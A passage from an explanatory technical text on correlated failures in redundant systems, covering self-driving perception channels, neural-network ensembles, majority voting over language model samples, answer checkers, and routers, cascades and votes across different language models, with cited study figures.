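In the last row, when one channel fails, the other also fails about 1% of the time. If the channels were independent, this would happen only 0.001% of the time. The ratio of these two rates is the value of c in the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, so c can be around 1,000 even when the correlation is only 0.01.

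Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimated how many labeled images it would take to show directly that perception errors in a self-driving car cause fatal accidents at no more than a twentieth of the rate for human drivers. Under their most favorable assumptions, this would take 1.5 trillion images, which would cost about €1.2 trillion to label at the German minimum wage. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million images and about €40 million. A correlation of 0.01 between the subsystems' failures would raise that to 37 billion images and about €29 billion.

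### How BMW's framework treats shared causes

In addition to using different sensors, BMW trained the three channels on separate data sets to make simultaneous failures less likely. Werling and colleagues warn that using different sensors can reduce shared influences but not remove them. They give the example of a stationary object, which the software for both radar and lidar sometimes has difficulty separating from the background, so both channels may miss it.

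Eckhardt and Lee's result about inputs of unequal difficulty applies to radar and lidar. If both sensors miss stationary obstacles more often than moving ones, they will both miss the same obstacle more often than the product of their overall miss rates, even if their errors are independent among stationary obstacles and among moving ones.

The framework therefore estimates failure rates separately for each hazardous scenario and models the causes that remain within each one. Engineers first list conditions that might affect a channel, such as rain, speed or the angle of the other vehicle, then vary them in test-track experiments. A condition with a weak effect stays in the model if it affects several channels, because its effect on the joint failure rate may be large.

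The engineers then draw a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each cause to the things it directly affects. They only need to estimate how each quantity depends on its direct causes, which takes much less data than estimating all the combinations. Rain, for example, reduces both tire grip and the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle. Treating these two effects as independent would understate the risk, because late detection and long braking distances tend to occur together. A simulation draws many random encounters from the network and calculates how often they end in injury.

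In the example of the partly blocked lane, the risk estimated from 100,000 simulated encounters was about ten times the limit, mainly because of the car's speed. At higher speeds, all three channels detected the obstacle later and the car needed more room to stop. The remedy in the example is to limit how much faster the car may go than traffic in the next lane. An additional sensor with the same delay would have helped less, since speed would have affected it too.

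Channels can also fail together if they all rely on neural networks, which may all misjudge an object unlike anything in their training data. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research architecture to address this. Several networks process the sensor data, and a voter excludes any whose output differs too much from the others. Because the networks could all give the same wrong answer, a separate monitor checks for unfamiliar objects. When it detects one, the car switches to simple geometric rules that group lidar points and fit rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. These rules do not depend on the networks' training, though a faulty lidar could still cause errors in both.

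### How correlated are neural networks' errors?

Gottschalk and colleagues measured error correlations between small neural networks on academic data sets, EMNIST (handwritten letters) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). For each data set, they compared pairs of networks that shared their training data, design and method of choosing starting weights against pairs that differed in all three. The last two columns of the table follow from the reported averages.

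| Pair of networks | Error correlation | Average error | Both wrong | Both wrong, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, same setup | 0.71 | 8.8% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Letters, different setup | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Photographs, same setup | 0.73 | 27.7% | 22% | 8% |
| Photographs, different setup | 0.65 | 33.7% | 26% | 11% |

Separate training data accounted for nearly all of the drop in correlation, while changing the design or the starting weights made almost no difference. The drop did not make the pairs safer, because the networks in the more varied pairs were less accurate, and both were wrong at the same time at least as often as before.

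The researchers then gave five networks different views of the same object, to imitate separate sensors. They rotated three-dimensional versions of handwritten digits to five angles and showed each network a flat image from one angle. The average correlation fell to 0.24. The networks erred on 25% of the digits on average, and at least three of the five were wrong on 18%. If their errors had been independent, that second figure would have been about 10%. A majority vote would have been no better than the best single network, which also had an error rate of 18%, but averaging the networks' probabilities cut the error to 11%.

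Five networks that all saw the same image of a letter gained much less. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.67. Each network misread about 9% of the letters, and a majority was wrong on 8%, whereas it would have been wrong on 0.6% if the errors were independent. Different inputs therefore reduced the correlation far more than different networks did, which supports using separate sensors. But the correlation of 0.24 with different inputs is still far too high to justify multiplying the rates of rare failures.

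Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to make the networks' errors more independent by penalizing a network during training for giving the same wrong answer as its partner. With two networks and a mild penalty, the correlation fell to about 0.5 and the pair's combined accuracy on letters rose by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but reduced the networks' average accuracy from over 91% to about 72%. With five networks, a strong penalty lowered the average correlation to 0.43 and raised the majority vote's error from 8% to 36%. Deep ensembles trained to disagree showed the same trade-off between independence and accuracy.

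The experiments used simple networks on small images, with error rates thousands of times higher than a car could tolerate. The five viewing angles are also more like five cameras than like a camera, a radar and a lidar. The results show that separate training and separate inputs do not guarantee independent errors, but the measured correlations are not reliable estimates for a real car.

### Evidence from real cameras and lidars

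In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on real sensor data from the same recorded drives and checked which of them found each object. The main data set, nuScenes, contained 187,544 labeled objects. The table gives the miss rates, the joint miss rate expected if the detectors missed objects independently, and the correlation between their misses.

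| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

Adding the camera to lidar reduced the share of missed objects from 39.8% to 31.2%. The camera helped more with some objects than others, and it alone found 16.8% of traffic cones but 2.9% of trucks. However, at every distance, both sensors missed the same object more often than they would if their errors were independent. Distance explains part of the overall correlation, because far objects are hard for both sensors to detect, but even within 10 meters joint misses were 1.8 times as frequent as independence predicts.

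The miss rates are far too high to represent a production car. Cao and colleagues used academic detectors and counted every labeled object in single frames, including distant and hidden ones, while a real car observes an object repeatedly as it approaches. A detection also counted only if it matched the object's position closely enough. The correlation for the rare misses that cause crashes could be lower or higher than 0.16. The comparison did not include radar, and the analysis did not cover weather or lighting.

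*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews faults in cameras, lidar and radar, including mismatched clocks between sensors and calibration that drifts with temperature. Earlier studies had found or examined such drift in both lidar and radar, so heat, like weather, is a possible shared cause of faults. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues also released software that inserts 94 kinds of fault into recorded data so that researchers can test how detectors respond. They do not estimate how often real sensors fail together.

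A count of sensors can also overstate a car's redundancy. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging a set of sensors by the failure conditions it covers, because each sensor supplies only part of the information the car needs. For instance, neither radar nor lidar can detect the color of a traffic light, so neither can back up the camera for that task.

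Separate channels may also be less accurate than a system that merges the data early. Cao and colleagues report mean average precision, which rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it raises false alarms. The lidar detector alone scored 65.5%, and a method that combined the two detectors' final outputs scored 66.7%. Four networks that merged camera and lidar data internally scored between 67.3% and 72.1%. Their designs differed in other ways too, so merging may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results suggest that a developer may have to give up some everyday accuracy for channels that are easier to test.

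### How much data it takes to show low correlation

Testing each channel separately cannot show whether their failures coincide. To find out, engineers have to run the channels on the same encounters and count the joint failures. In a system with two parallel channels, a joint failure is a failure of the whole system, so measuring how often these occur requires the large test that redundancy was supposed to avoid.

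Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how many encounters it takes to verify that two channels fail almost independently. If each channel fails with probability p, the correlation between their failures can be no larger than about p for the joint failure rate to stay near p². The uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so measuring the correlation that precisely takes about 2.7/p² encounters, or 27 billion for p = 10⁻⁵. Testing the complete system directly to a failure rate of p² takes about 3/p² encounters without a failure, or 30 billion for the same p.

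A test with fewer encounters is easier to run but proves less. Thirty million encounters without a joint failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the two channels fail together at most once in ten million encounters. That limit corresponds to a correlation of about 0.01 and is 1,000 times higher than the joint failure rate calculated by multiplying the channels' separate failure rates.

Redundancy can still reduce the testing needed when engineers know which shared causes of failure to look for. If a dangerous condition occurs in one encounter out of 10,000, it takes about 30,000 ordinary encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. On a test track, engineers can stage the same condition hundreds of times and measure how often the channels fail together. For causes no one has anticipated, Werling and colleagues rely on monitoring after release. A team reviews every fallback maneuver,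 such as an automatic safe stop, across the customer fleet, and the system is shut down immediately in areas where unexpected clusters appear.

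## Majority voting over repeated answers from one language model

Developers also build ensembles from a single language model by asking it the same question many times and taking the most common answer. Unlike the sensors in a self-driving car, which at least receive different data, these answers all come from the same training and weights and differ only by chance.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running the model picks one. In greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question nearly always gets the same response. More often, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to add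 up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 78%, 20% and 2%. Each token becomes part of the text that the model continues, so one unusual word early on can lead to different reasoning and a different answer.

### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) made use of this randomness in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted models to write out their reasoning, sampled 40 responses to each question, and took a plurality vote over the final answers, ignoring the reasoning. In one question, a 60-mile bike trip had a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. Asked for the distance between the stops, the model answered 40 miles under greedy decoding because it did not subtract the last 15. Two random samples reached the correct answer,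 25 miles, through different reasoning. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct reasoning tends to agree on a final answer more often than incorrect reasoning does.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, voting cut the error rate of Google's PaLM model from 43.5% with greedy decoding to 25.6%. If each response had been equally likely to be right on every question, at 56.5%, the vote would have erred about 20% of the time with all wrong responses giving the same answer, and almost never with wrong responses giving many different answers.

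Voting over random samples also worked better than voting over different prompts. With LaMDA, another Google model, greedy decoding solved 17.1% of the GSM8K problems. A vote over 40 prompts, which showed the same worked examples in different orders, solved 19.2%, and a vote over 40 random samples solved 27.7%.

### The limit of repeated sampling

As the number of samples grows, the share of responses giving each answer approaches the probability that the model gives that answer. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) proved in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that the vote therefore settles on the model's most likely answer. The vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which that answer is right.

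Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly on 70% of questions and a 30% chance on the other 30%. Suppose also that whenever it gets a particular question wrong, it gives the same wrong answer. A single response is then right on average on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 51% of questions. The table shows the accuracy of majority voting for this model. The last column shows what the accuracy would be if every response had a 51% chance of being right on every question.

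| Responses | Easier questions | Harder questions | All questions | If all were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 51% | 51% |
| 5 | 68% | 16% | 53% | 52% |
| 25 | 85% | 2% | 60% | 54% |
| 101 | 98% | under 0.1% | 69% | 58% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 70% | 100% |

Voting raises accuracy from 51% to at most 70%. Because the questions differ in difficulty, accuracy rises faster at first but then levels off. If every question were equally hard, with a 51% chance of a correct answer, voting would need about 700 answers per question to reach 70%, but accuracy would keep rising after that.

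In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this limit on 13 small open models. They estimated how often each model gave each answer and used these frequencies to predict the accuracy of votes of up to 30 responses. The predictions were off by 0.5 percentage points on average. On each of the five question sets, the predicted limit of voting was only 0.4 to 1.2 points above the accuracy of a single response.

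One reason is that the prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning, so random sampling had little opportunity to change the answer. Two of the models reasoned first anyway, and majority voting over 30 responses improved their accuracy by about seven and three points. For one of the other models, raising the temperature made it more likely that at least one response was right, but it did not improve the majority vote because the more varied responses were spread over wrong answers.

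### Why more samples can hurt

On the harder questions in the example, voting lowers accuracy from 30% to zero. Chen and colleagues give a real case from a fact-checking test, in which a GPT-3.5 model chose the correct verdict on a claim 34% of the time and one wrong verdict 56% of the time. A vote over many responses to that claim would almost never choose the correct verdict.

Total accuracy can therefore rise and then fall as the number of samples grows. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model is right 85% of the time on easy questions, which make up 60% of the total, and 40% of the time on hard ones. A single response is right 67% of the time overall, a vote of five 71%, and a vote over unlimited samples 60%. Five votes raise accuracy on the easy questions to 97%, while accuracy on the hard ones falls more slowly. Chen and colleagues saw this rise and fall on the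 500 claims in the fact-checking test.

Voting can also raise average accuracy while making a correct answer less likely on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 responses from two small models to each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were larger on average than the losses. A question can lose no more than its starting accuracy, and the largest loss was 47 percentage points, while a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70.

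### Scattered and repeated wrong answers

As in the random forest with ten classes, a vote can be right even when most voters are wrong, if the wrong votes are spread over many different answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and each of 70 wrong answers 1% of the time. Forty responses will contain about 12 votes for the correct answer and rarely more than three for any one wrong answer.

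If one wrong answer has a probability of 25% instead, the correct answer leads by an average of only two votes after 40 responses, with a standard deviation of almost five. The expected lead reaches twice its standard deviation only after about 900 responses. If the wrong answer has a probability of 35%, majority voting eventually selects it.

Models that reason at length before answering seem more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. On 500 math problems, switching it on in the smaller model raised from 38% to 51% the chance that two wrong responses to the same problem matched. The chance rose in all ten comparisons, across both models and five sets of questions.

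This makes wrong answers harder to outvote, but reasoning also made them less common. With reasoning, the share of questions on which fewer than half of eight responses were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. On the 500 math problems, voting over eight responses removed about a quarter of the errors, whether or not the models reasoned first.

### Eight attempts at olympiad problems

Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, looked for ways to improve voting in AIMO 3, a competition in which AI systems had five hours on a single graphics processor to solve 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Nitarach's system used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which attempted each problem eight times and could write and run Python code during each attempt. The vote gave slightly more weight to confident attempts. Over 21 runs, the system solved an average of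 39.3 problems per run.

Nitarach started from the formula for the effective number of votes. If the attempts' errors had a correlation of 0.3, an illustrative value that was not measured, eight attempts would be worth 8/(1 + 7 × 0.3), or about 2.6, independent votes. To make the attempts less alike, Nitarach wrote three alternative prompts, instructing the model to try small cases first, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem and recall standard techniques.

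| Attempts with the original prompt | Attempts with alternative prompts | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| 5 | 3 | 40 |
| 3 | 5 | 40 |
| 2 | 6 | 38 |
| 0 | 8, all small cases | 37 |
| 0 | 8, all working backwards | 39 |
| 0 | 8, all classifying | 36 |

Nitarach concluded that more varied prompts made the system worse. The evidence for harm is weak, because the table has one run of each variant and the unchanged system's scores had a standard deviation of 1.7. There is no sign of a substantial benefit either. With a further prompt, which asked for code first, the system solved 41 problems in the first run but 38 and 34 in two repeat runs. The alternative prompts did somewhat worse than the original when used alone, so any gain from variety probably had to offset less accurate attempts.

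Nitarach also argued that the prompts had nothing to improve, because the measured correlation between attempts was already negative. But the negative value is an artifact of the formula, which uses the attempts at one problem at a time. For N attempts, it always gives −1/(N − 1), or −0.14 for eight, as long as some are right and some are wrong. Finding out whether attempts fail together requires comparing their results across problems.

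The choice of model mattered much more than the prompts. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, with the same eight attempts and time limit, solved 31.0 problems on average over three runs. Increasing the number of attempts to 32 lowered its score to 26, because each attempt had less time.

The competition's hosts estimated that 20 attempts by gpt-oss-120b would include at least one correct answer on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, roughly six more than were solved on average by majority voting over eight attempts. The gap comes partly from the extra attempts and partly from correct answers that were outvoted.

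### How often strong agreement is wrong

Wang and colleagues found that agreement among responses was correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested using low agreement as a sign that a model is unsure. Some systems now also accept an answer when agreement is high. Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined how safe this is, using data from 53 participants in a graduate course who each drew 50 responses per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models.

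On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's responses agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On the same questions, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached this level of agreement in 62% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of them. The larger model's responses agreed more often but were not more accurate overall.

Part of the agreement may come from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer dropped from 50% to 29%, though the sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely. A few of the questions may also have wrong answer keys, which would make the measured error rates too high.

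The GPT-4.1 models date from 2025 and do not reason at length before answering. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step lowered the error rate of its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. A smaller check on newer Anthropic models used ten responses to each of 48 questions. High-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Agreement is more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Ding calculated that stopping once a consensus had formed would have used 60% fewer responses with the same error rate. This works even when the consensus is wrong, since more responses would rarely have changed the majority answer. Giving confident responses more weight does not seem to help much. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting responses by confidence on eight models and five sets of questions, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly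 better than a plain vote.

### Voting and checking

A reliable checker can pick out a correct response even if there is only one. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the probability that 500 attempts include at least one solution is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%. A vote would fail if any wrong answer came up more than 1% of the time. Proof checkers such as Lean are close to fully reliable because they verify every step of a proof. Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the correct one, can miss mistakes on other inputs.

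*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) compared how often the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a correct response to competition math problems with how often a correct response was selected. Going from 100 to 10,000 responses per problem raised the share of problems with at least one correct response from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from selecting answers by majority voting or with a reward model (a model trained to score responses) was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

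More varied responses help a checker more than a vote. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains that a checker benefits from any increase in the chance that at least one response is correct, while a vote benefits only if the correct answer gains votes relative to the most common wrong answer.

An unreliable checker sets a limit of its own. Suppose the system submits a random response from those that the checker accepts. If a response is correct with probability p, and the checker accepts correct responses with probability a and wrong ones with probability f, the system's accuracy on that question can never exceed:

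pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

If each response has a 10% chance of being correct, a checker that accepts every correct response and 5% of wrong ones limits accuracy to 69%, however many responses the model produces. Iyengar (2026) derives this limit in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* and shows that the checker's error rate depends on the model it checks. On a standard set of programming problems, the original unit tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by the weak model Vicuna-7B but 31% of those by GPT-4o, probably because the stronger model's mistakes were subtler.

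Using language models to check answers can bring back shared errors. On 500 math problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight models. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. But on GPQA, the same change cut that share by a quarter.

Even a perfect checker cannot select an answer that no response contains. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) asked three open reasoning models 150 competition math questions and drew 16 responses per question from each model. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one response was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer therefore appeared among the responses only 43% of the time.

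Ma and Zhang then had each model write eight programs to answer each question, and replaced the majority-vote answer when at least six programs agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 questions and made no correct answers wrong. Using eight more ordinary responses instead of the programs, under the same rule, had almost no effect.

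## Combining different language models

Repeated answers from one language model share any mistakes built into its weights. Models from different companies have different weights and partly different training data, so they may fail on different questions. The simplest way to combine them is a vote. A router picks one model to answer each question. A cascade tries a cheap model first and passes the question to a more expensive one if the cheap model's confidence seems low. In a mixture-of-agents, several models write drafts, and an aggregator model uses them to write the final answer.

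### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. They used the multiple-choice results of more than 350 models, mostly from two leaderboards (public rankings of models). On HELM, which had 71 models and four-option questions, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

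Unlike the error correlation ρ, this measure covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how common those questions are. It still matters for a vote because identical wrong answers are harder to outvote.

More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. According to the equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to the HELM data, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions that both get wrong. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is 74%. Agreement between models from the same company was about 2 percentage points higher on HELM and 7 points higher on Hugging Face, where a shared base architecture added another 8.

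Common ancestry is one cause of shared mistakes, but models from different companies also tend to make mistakes on the same questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured error correlations among 15 recent models on a mix of tests. The average correlation was 0.53 for models from the same company and 0.46 for models from different companies, so using different companies' models reduced it only slightly.

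Other causes lie in the questions. Some have a tempting wrong option, and these may make up most of the questions that accurate models still get wrong. That could explain part of the high agreement among accurate models even if they have not become more alike. Others require information that the models lack. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. Some of the hardest depended on a document the models did not have, or on a court ruling too recent to be in their training data.

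The test can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in a comparison had missed. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and some of this agreement came from flaws in the test. Measured error overlap can therefore include cases where the models were right.

### The all-wrong ceiling

Chen's study concerns the all-wrong rate β, the share of questions on which every model is wrong. Any method that outputs one model's answer has an accuracy of at most 1 − β, because on those questions every answer it could pick is wrong. A perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever there is one, reaches this limit.

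A system that selects one of several models' answers can be right only when at least one model is right. If the best single model has an error rate of e, and all the models are wrong together on a fraction β of questions, selection can reduce the error rate by at most e − β. This limit applies to votes, routers and cascades, but not to a mixture-of-agents whose aggregator writes an answer that appears in none of the drafts.

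Chen shows that with three or more models, pairwise correlations do not determine β, although developers often use the average of these correlations to judge whether combining models will help. The table gives an example with three models, A, B and C, and four equally common questions.

| Question | Models that are wrong, first case | Models that are wrong, second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
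| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both cases, each model is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet β is 0% in the first case and 25% in the second.

A low β does not guarantee an accurate majority vote either. If the models that get a question wrong all give the same wrong answer, a majority vote is right on only one question in the first case and on three in the second. A perfect selector would be right on all four questions in the first case and on three in the second.

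### Sixty-seven models on the same problems

Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 companies on MATH-500, a set of competition problems without answer options. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, so β was 5.2%. The best single model was right on 83.6% of the problems, and a perfect selector would have been right on 94.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, β would have been practically zero.

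Chen predicted β from the correlations using a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that gives each language model a hidden score on each problem. A language model errs if its score falls below a threshold. The scores follow a bell curve and are correlated strongly enough to match how often pairs of language models err together. The predicted β was 2.1% with one correlation for all pairs and 2.3% with a separate correlation for each pair. That is seven or eight problems out of 330, compared with the 17 observed.

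The hidden scores had an average correlation of 0.78, while the right-or-wrong results had one of 0.53. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used 0.53 instead of 0.78, which made the observed β look 32 times as high as predicted rather than 2.5 times.

The estimate of β depends on only 17 problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of the 17 could be grading errors, since a wrong answer key makes every model look wrong. Chen had already replaced one grading program whose score for a wordy model was off by 26 percentage points. On a harder set of 298 math problems, all the models failed the same 13. On 63 difficult programming problems, all 18 models tested failed the same five.

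Problems that every model gets wrong would explain why pairwise correlations underestimate β. Suppose all models fail on the same 5% of problems, and each independently fails on 20% of the rest. Two models are then both wrong on 8.8% of problems, and five are all wrong on 5.03%, but adding more models can never bring β below 5%. In a Gaussian copula, β keeps falling toward zero as models are added, unless their scores are perfectly correlated. Chen's data fit this explanation. The copula matched β for pairs of models, as it must, but underestimated it by more as the pool grew.

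Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) found in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that a Gaussian copula described the joint errors of 12 models well. The two results may be compatible, because Turkmen and colleagues used true-or-false questions and fewer models, and joint failures seem to be rarer when models choose from a list.

### Why multiple-choice tests hide joint failures

On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, 52 models answered the same 130 multiple-choice questions, and they never all missed the same one. Chen then removed the options and had 18 models answer in their own words, with five language models as graders. All 18 were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, a β of 12.7%. β is 3.8% if one grader's approval is enough to count an answer as correct, and 24.1% if all five must approve. Part of the increase from the multiple-choice version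 may come from using fewer models, since 18 are more likely to all fail than 52. But average accuracy also fell, from 66% to 51%, for the 11 models that took both versions.

Lucky guesses probably explain much of the difference. If 18 models guessed at random among four options, they would all miss a question only 0.6% of the time. A lucky guess raises the ceiling of 1 − β, but no selector could reliably pick it, because nothing distinguishes it from a wrong guess.

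The same problem affects the Colombian law results. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues concluded that the models collectively know the answers. But if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. The models did far better than random guessing, with individual accuracies of 58% to 91%, but the 98.4% figure is not evidence of that.

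### Routers and cascades

Routers have to predict which model will be right before seeing any answers. Chen tested four routers with a pool of 15 models on a mix of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 92.3% of the questions, and a perfect selector would have been right on 96.7%.

The most successful router reached 90.6% accuracy on questions held back from training, compared with 90.1% for the best single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two more elaborate routers did worse than the best model. The fourth router, GPT-5-mini with a summary of each model's strengths, sent every question to the best model. Chen's explanation is that the wording of a question reveals little about which strong model will get it right. Chen trained no routers on the larger pool of 67 models.

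*The Capability Frontier* (2026) gives a more optimistic estimate. For 21 models on 16 benchmarks, a perfect selector, which chooses the right model for every question, would cut errors by 54% at the same cost as the best single model. However, Chen's routers achieved almost none of the gain possible with perfect selection.

Routing is easier when models have obvious specialties. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three small models, one for general use, one for programming and one for mathematics. The best model averaged 54.7% across tests of general knowledge, code and mathematics. Sending each test to the model suited to it would have raised the average to 61.7% with no extra model calls. This gain depends on identifying the type of question, which was easy here.

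A cascade can use the first model's answer, as well as the question, to determine whether to pass the question to a second model. In Chen's test, GPT-5-nano answered each question five times, and the cascade passed the question to Claude Opus 4.8 if the answers disagreed. GPT-5-nano was right 74.8% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 was right 92.1% of the time. On held-out questions, the cascade was 11 percentage points more accurate than one that passed on randomly chosen questions at the same cost.

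If low agreement identified the small model's errors perfectly, the cascade could match the large model's accuracy by sending it only 18.8% of questions. The large model would answer 92.1% of those correctly, adding the missing 17.3 points. This assumes that the large model is as accurate on the small model's errors as on other questions. That is unlikely because the models share errors, so a real cascade would need to send more questions. The main advantage of a cascade is therefore its lower cost, and Chen's results do not show it exceeding the large model's accuracy.

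### The vote against its best member

A strong model can do better alone than in a vote with two weaker ones, as with the three classifiers that erred on 10%, 30% and 30% of inputs. If the strong model errs on 10% of yes-or-no questions and all errors are independent, two weaker models with equal error rates must each err on less than 25% for the vote to beat it. Shared errors make a gain harder to achieve because the weaker models correct fewer of the strong model's mistakes.

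Combining large groups of models often brings little improvement or makes results worse. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on three benchmarks. The table gives error rates in percent for these models and for the Colombian law test. The averages and the upper limits for independent errors are calculated from the published accuracies.

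| Test | Average member | Majority vote | Vote if errors were independent | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15 models | 25.4 | 15.7 | at most 2 | 9.5 |
| VQAv2, 17 models | 21.3 | 13.8 | under 1 | 13.7 |
| TextVQA, 17 models | 27.5 | 14.3 | at most 3 | 17.1 |
| GQA, 17 models | 42.4 | 36.3 | at most 27 | 35.8 |

On questions about Colombian law, the vote among 15 models made over a third fewer errors than the average model. It scored 84.3%, still well below the 90.5% of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Manrique and colleagues attribute the gap to correlated errors, and models that missed the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Unequal ability also contributed, because eight of the models answered less than 75% of the questions correctly, and those eight alone could form a majority.

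Five of the 17 models that Bugaud combined were versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Errors were more strongly correlated between models in the same family (0.67 on VQAv2) than between models in different families (0.53). By one measure, the 17 models together were equivalent to only about three independent voters. On 2.5% of VQAv2 questions, the best model was right but a vote weighted by accuracy was wrong, which Bugaud attributes to the overrepresented family.

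Giving each family a single vote corrected about a quarter of those failures. It also introduced new mistakes, because weak families gained influence, and overall accuracy fell from 86.7% to 86.6%. The number of Qwen models explains only some of the failures, and the rest must have had other causes, including wrong answers shared across families.

TextVQA, which involves reading text in images, is the only test in the table where the vote clearly outperformed the best single model. Of the three image benchmarks, it had the lowest error correlations and the smallest gap between the best model and the next best. The vote did worse than the best model on GQA, which had the highest correlations and the largest gap. Three benchmarks are too few to separate the effect of the correlations from that of the gap.

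Voting compares less favorably when cost is included. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports a medical test in which a vote of 12 models was right 88.0% of the time and the best single model 88.3%, though the vote cost 10.2 times as much. The best group of four scored 89.4% at 3.1 times the single model's cost, but that group was chosen after the results were known. *BioEVAL* (2026) reports a similar gain on bioengineering questions, from 90.0% to 92.5%, for the best group of five, which was also chosen on the questions used to test it.

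A vote among randomly chosen models is, on average, less accurate than the best model in the group. Across all 455 possible groups of three from Chen's pool of 15 models, the average gap was 2 percentage points on the easier tests and 10 points on a harder one.

### Mixing models or resampling the best one

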